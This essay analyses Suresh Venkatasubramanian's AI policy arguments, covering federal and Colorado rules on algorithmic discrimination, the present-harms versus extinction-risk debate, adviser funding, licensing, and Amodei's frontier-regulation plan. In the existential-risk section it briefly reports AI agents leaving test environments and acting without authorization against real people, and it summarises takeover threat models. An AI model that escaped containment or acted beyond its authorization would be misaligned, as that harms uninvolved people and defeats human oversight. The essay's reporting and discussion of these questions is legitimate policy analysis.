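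The budget office issued those practices in memo M-24-10 in March 2024. An agency using AI in ways that affected people's rights had to test the system in realistic conditions, look for and reduce discrimination, notify people, and give them access to human review. An agency that had not complied by December 1, 2024, had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. The memo listed predictive policing and many uses of face recognition as presumed to affect rights, which partly filled the gap critics had found. It did not apply to private companies or national security systems.

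Venkatasubramanian also made the argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. In January 2023 he was one of several witnesses at its public hearing on automated systems in employment. That May the EEOC published guidance that applied the 80% rule to hiring software and warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's product.

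President Trump revoked both of Biden's orders on January 20, 2025, and the EEOC took down its AI guidance the same month. In April the budget office replaced the 2024 memo with M-25-21. The new memo still requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it, and offer a way to appeal. It drops the separate duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

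Later that April, Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Rejected job applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But these cases are much harder to bring without an agency's help, because an applicant usually sees only one decision, while an agency investigating an employer can demand the records needed to compare hiring rates.

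### Colorado's law and federal pre-emption

Colorado came closest to making the discrimination principle a general duty for private companies. Its 2024 AI Act defined algorithmic discrimination much as the Blueprint did and required companies that built or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent it. Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. Legislators then delayed the act, and it never took effect.

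On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the new law removes the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also drops annual impact assessments but keeps disclosure and recordkeeping requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

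PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes a kinder view, saying the law now focuses on real-world outcomes instead of the technology. That is a fair description of its scope. The old act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, while the new one applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new scope is closer to the Blueprint's test, but a focus on outcomes achieves less if companies don't have to compare outcomes for different groups.

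The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though its enforcement is uncertain. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier act in April 2026, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. Meanwhile, the attorney general has continued to write the detailed rules.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The draft kept the January date and offered businesses only a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after the final rules and for a narrower definition of material influence. That definition matters when, for example, a recruiter reads every application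 but sees the software's score first, because the score may shape the decision even though a person makes it.

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could still undo Colorado's rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July 2026 singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. In June 2026, LawFuel had called it an open question whether the state's new law would survive a pre-emption challenge. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, and in late October Colorado was still preparing to apply its new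 law.

### What survives in binding rules

In 2022 Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that there was "no point waiting for one big thing to happen" in Congress and that state legislators could write the principles into their own rules. His center reported testimony on bills in states including Connecticut, where a new AI law began to apply in October 2026. Mills reports that the law requires employers to disclose in formal layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI.

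His center at Brown, CNTR, also studies such legislation systematically. In January 2026 it published a study of 1,804 AI bills with the ACLU, and in March it launched a public portal for AISLE, its framework for assessing AI bills. This work can show what legislators propose far better than a few famous bills can. It is less useful for measuring protection, because most bills never become law. A law can also change before it protects anyone, as happened with Colorado's 2024 act, which would have scored as a success for the discrimination principle when Polis signed it.

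The Blueprint's procedural safeguards have lasted best. Federal agencies must still test and monitor important systems and offer appeals, and Colorado's law calls for disclosure and human review. The Blueprint deserves only part of the credit, because it drew many of these ideas from existing law and practice. The duty to look for discrimination has fared much worse. One exception is a 2024 rule from six federal agencies that requires mortgage lenders to have safeguards against discrimination in software that estimates home values. The agencies were already planning that rule when the Blueprint listed their plan as an example of good practice.

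Suppose a hiring program in Colorado rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. If the new law takes effect as planned, a rejected applicant should be able to learn that software influenced the decision and ask for a human to review it. She could also sue under the older civil rights laws, but she may never find out that the disparity exists. The 2024 act would have required the employer to take reasonable care to prevent the disparity, but the new law does not.

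## Present harms or existential risk: his argument and the replies

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October, as Congress considered what to regulate first, Venkatasubramanian described to the Senate the AI law he wanted and, in comments to Politico, criticized the campaign to prevent extinction from AI.

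### What he asked the Senate for

Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held a series of AI Insight Forums at which executives, researchers and advocates advised senators. In *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, his remarks to the October 24 forum, Venkatasubramanian (2023) argued that equity and innovation do not conflict, and that executives who say they do are offering "a false choice". His examples were tools that researchers built to prevent a harm and then found useful for something else. Methods for explaining a model's decisions let people appeal mistakes, and have also helped scientists understand patterns that AI found in cosmology and chemistry data. Privacy techniques let analysts draw conclusions from US census data while protecting individuals.

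The examples show that work on fairness can have benefits elsewhere, but not that it never has drawbacks. In the 2014 paper he wrote with Feldman and others, fully repairing the German credit data by age left the predictions no better than chance. He acknowledged to senators that careful work gives a firm no competitive advantage if the firm loses out in the short term to rivals that skip it, which is why he wanted a law that binds all companies.

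He also said it was not enough for companies to evaluate themselves. They should "show their work to an independent authority", as makers of cars, planes and drugs already do without giving up their trade secrets.

His third request was to keep access to powerful AI open. He thought more people would then contribute ideas and real competition would improve the technology. He asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act and establish a National AI Research Resource, because only a few companies could afford the resources needed to innovate. He also argued that systems become safer when anyone can test them, citing a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in which people probed language models for flaws.

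The safety argument works well when outsiders test a model on the company's own servers, because the company can fix what they find. The remarks do not distinguish this case from models that anyone can download, for which the argument is weaker because the developer can't recall the copies.

### "Speculative science fiction"

Politico had published his criticisms eleven days earlier. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) described how Open Philanthropy, a funder closely aligned with effective altruism, was paying for AI advisers and research in Washington. Venkatasubramanian called the movement's focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction" that bordered on "fearmongering". He wanted to know what the claims were based on, how likely they were to come true, and how certain anyone was.

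Researchers had been writing about all three questions for years. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda, argued that AI could threaten human survival without reaching human-level intelligence. Brauner and Chan gave a short version of the case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), two months before the Politico article. They argued that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and that competition pushes companies to release systems before testing them properly and to replace human workers with them. If AI comes to outperform people at planning, persuasion and inventing technology, and also runs much of the economy and the military, they wrote, systems with the wrong goals could push humanity aside or wipe it out.

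In a well-known survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction, according to Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). But that number summarizes opinions, and nobody can check it against past cases. Experts also differ a great deal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports what experts called the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible, while another said the pressing problem was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

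*Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers the charge of fearmongering by arguing that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. An engineer who grounds a plane because it has an estimated 1% chance of crashing is not fearmongering, even though the plane would probably land safely. That seems right, but the engineer has crash records and test data. Without some evidence about likelihood, people would have to take seriously any disaster that someone can imagine, so Venkatasubramanian's questions still need answers.

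By late 2026 there was more evidence on the first of them. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that some AI agents had left their test environments and taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

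Observation therefore supports two parts of the argument for existential risk, that AI can speed up its own development and that it sometimes acts in ways nobody authorized, which makes those parts much harder to call science fiction. But METR studied one company, and faster progress is not itself a catastrophe. For extinction to follow, AI would also have to gain enough power to defeat human attempts to stop it, and those attempts would have to fail. The new evidence does not give a probability for either, so the likelihood and the certainty he asked about are still matters of judgment.

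### Whether Congress gets one shot

His second criticism was that lawmakers might focus on extinction instead of AI systems already in use. "There's a sense that we get one shot" before Congress loses interest, he told Politico. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, shared this worry. A spokesman for RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI.

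Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this worry in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The control group read none. Participants then rated different risks, including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

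The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

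One contrary result came from the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed significance after correction. The third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people, found a small, non-significant increase. So the evidence is fairly good that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about discrimination or job losses.

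A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a congressional committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. The first two experiments also asked people to rank risks, which comes closer to that choice, but the published conclusion rests on the separate ratings. Reading five headlines is also unlike months of meetings with advisers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

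Records of attention and money from 2023 also suggest that concern about extinction did not displace concern about present harms. Google searches for prominent critics of present harms, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, held steady or rose after extinction became a major news story that spring. Large foundations continued to fund their organizations, and in November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. President Biden's main AI order, issued that October, covered bias, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous models. But three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November covered topics related to existential risk.

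These records can't show what would have happened without the alarm about extinction. Perhaps the foundations would have given more, or perhaps the alarm brought new money to the whole field. The records also contain little about how legislators divide their time. A direct test would compare hearings, staff hours and bills on each subject before and after the surge of concern, and preferably make the same comparison in a legislature where the surge was weaker.

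Later events in Congress complicate the argument that concern about extinction displaced attention to present harms. A later Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, reported that companies led by IBM and Meta were campaigning against rules for frontier models. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said a year earlier that such models "freaked" him out, now wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" before he would legislate. Venkatasubramanian had asked a similar question. If Congress had only one chance to legislate, the people worried about extinction had not secured it either.

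### Who pays the advisers

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology advisers in government. By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked for Schumer's three main Senate partners on AI legislation, though at least one fellow focused on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $30 million to OpenAI and had a senior staff member on Anthropic's board. Its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

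Venkatasubramanian feared that these advisers could steer Congress toward certain policies without lawmakers knowing about the conflicts of interest. "It's all kind of hidden," he said. He compared the network to the one former Google head Eric Schmidt had built in Washington.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that the organization had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. He said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, that the employee on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company, and that many grantees did not share the funder's concern about catastrophe. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies, select fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular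 offices. Both organizations noted that other groups, such as TechCongress, also pay for congressional fellows.

These replies mostly deal with personal profit. A funder can have no financial stake and still want particular laws. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

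Horizon listed placements on its website, so "hidden" is too strong for the whole arrangement. But a senator's staff could easily take advice from a fellow without knowing who originally funded the program. The article does not show that any fellow changed a bill. Disclosure would address much of the problem either way, and it would apply equally to fellows whose funders care about civil rights.

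### Whether licensing protects the leaders

Some of the same advisers favored licensing, which two senators had included in a legislative framework. Venkatasubramanian said that limiting who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies an advantage. He summarized the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." The leading companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had urged Congress to require it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

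Levine argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and so help smaller ones, which build less dangerous systems and would need no license. Both men could be right about different companies. Suppose a license requires $20 million of tests. A start-up whose small model falls below the threshold would pay nothing. The tests would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion frontier project but 20% to the cost of a $100 million project by a challenger trying to catch up. The rules would therefore help the start-up compete with the leaders until it tried to build a frontier model itself.

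In June 2026, a US executive order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restriction amounted to a blanket ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, because Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans and some of its own staff were foreign. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

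According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the department first let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the restrictions on both models less than three weeks after imposing them. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. As of October, the administration had still not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

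The withdrawal hurt Anthropic, a leading company, which fits Levine's point about who bears the burden. It also weakens the idea that frontier companies can count on controlling the licensing system. But Anthropic's large rivals were best placed to take its customers, and three weeks is too short to show whether new companies can enter the market. An unpublished rule probably favors firms that already have lawyers and contacts in Washington, which would support Venkatasubramanian's argument.

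The episode also exposed a danger that neither man raised in the Politico article, which is that a government could use its power over AI models to punish a company. People disputed whether the government acted over security or because of its earlier quarrel with Anthropic about military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this "the worst version" of licensing, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal might work quite differently, so the case is weak evidence about licensing in general.

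Venkatasubramanian's own proposals are closer to licensing than his criticism of it suggests. He wants AI companies to show their work as makers of planes and drugs do, and in the United States a new drug or airliner needs government approval before sale. He could consistently oppose requiring a license to build AI while supporting approval of each product. For a frontier developer, though, the two requirements may have much the same effect, since a company that cannot release a model has little commercial reason to train it.

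### Where the two camps ask for the same thing

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). It has five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He opposes stopping or pausing development altogether.

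The first three resemble the Blueprint's calls for testing before release and independent evaluation. They also fit Venkatasubramanian's demand, in his Senate remarks, that companies answer to an independent authority. Amodei wants the embedded evaluators to have access similar to that of employees, which would address a common complaint among outside auditors of automated systems.

Brauner and Chan explain why the two agendas overlap. In their view, the hospital program that used patients' costs to measure need is an early example of a general problem: developers cannot reliably make a system do what they intend. They also blame competition and weak accountability for both present harms and the risk of extinction, and recommend independent audits for both.

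Evaluators who share a procedure can still test for different things, and a model could pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a hospital wants to use a frontier model to rank patients for extra care. An evaluator working from the Blueprint would check whether equally sick patients get equal scores, while one worried about catastrophe would check whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen or evades human control.

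The last two elements have no counterpart in the Blueprint. Amodei would have a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That delay makes sense if the danger comes from AI improving faster than people can check it, but it would not address present harms.

The two camps also differ over whom to trust. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepted Amodei's earlier warning about a commercial race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's November plan goes beyond self-regulation by calling for legislation, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that it received a "chilly reception outside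 Anthropic".

### His remarks in 2025

Venkatasubramanian returned to fears about AI in a July 2025 video interview, Brown University's *Brown computer scientist on generative AI’s opportunities, threats*. "It's not alive. It's not conscious. It's us," he said. The university reported that he considered many of the fears overblown and saw AI as another technology that extends what people can do, like a calculator.

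Amodei also writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. But some agents in the British tests took actions that their users never asked for, which a calculator does not do. People are still responsible for building and releasing those agents, even if they cannot predict what the agents will do.

In the same interview, Venkatasubramanian said that generative AI gave "kind of B-minus / C-plus answers". He thought work that needed creativity, thinking or experience was safe from "systems in existence today". Less than a year later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models produced most of the code at major AI companies and had made similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. The grade no longer describes the best models, although Venkatasubramanian was speaking only of those available in 2025.
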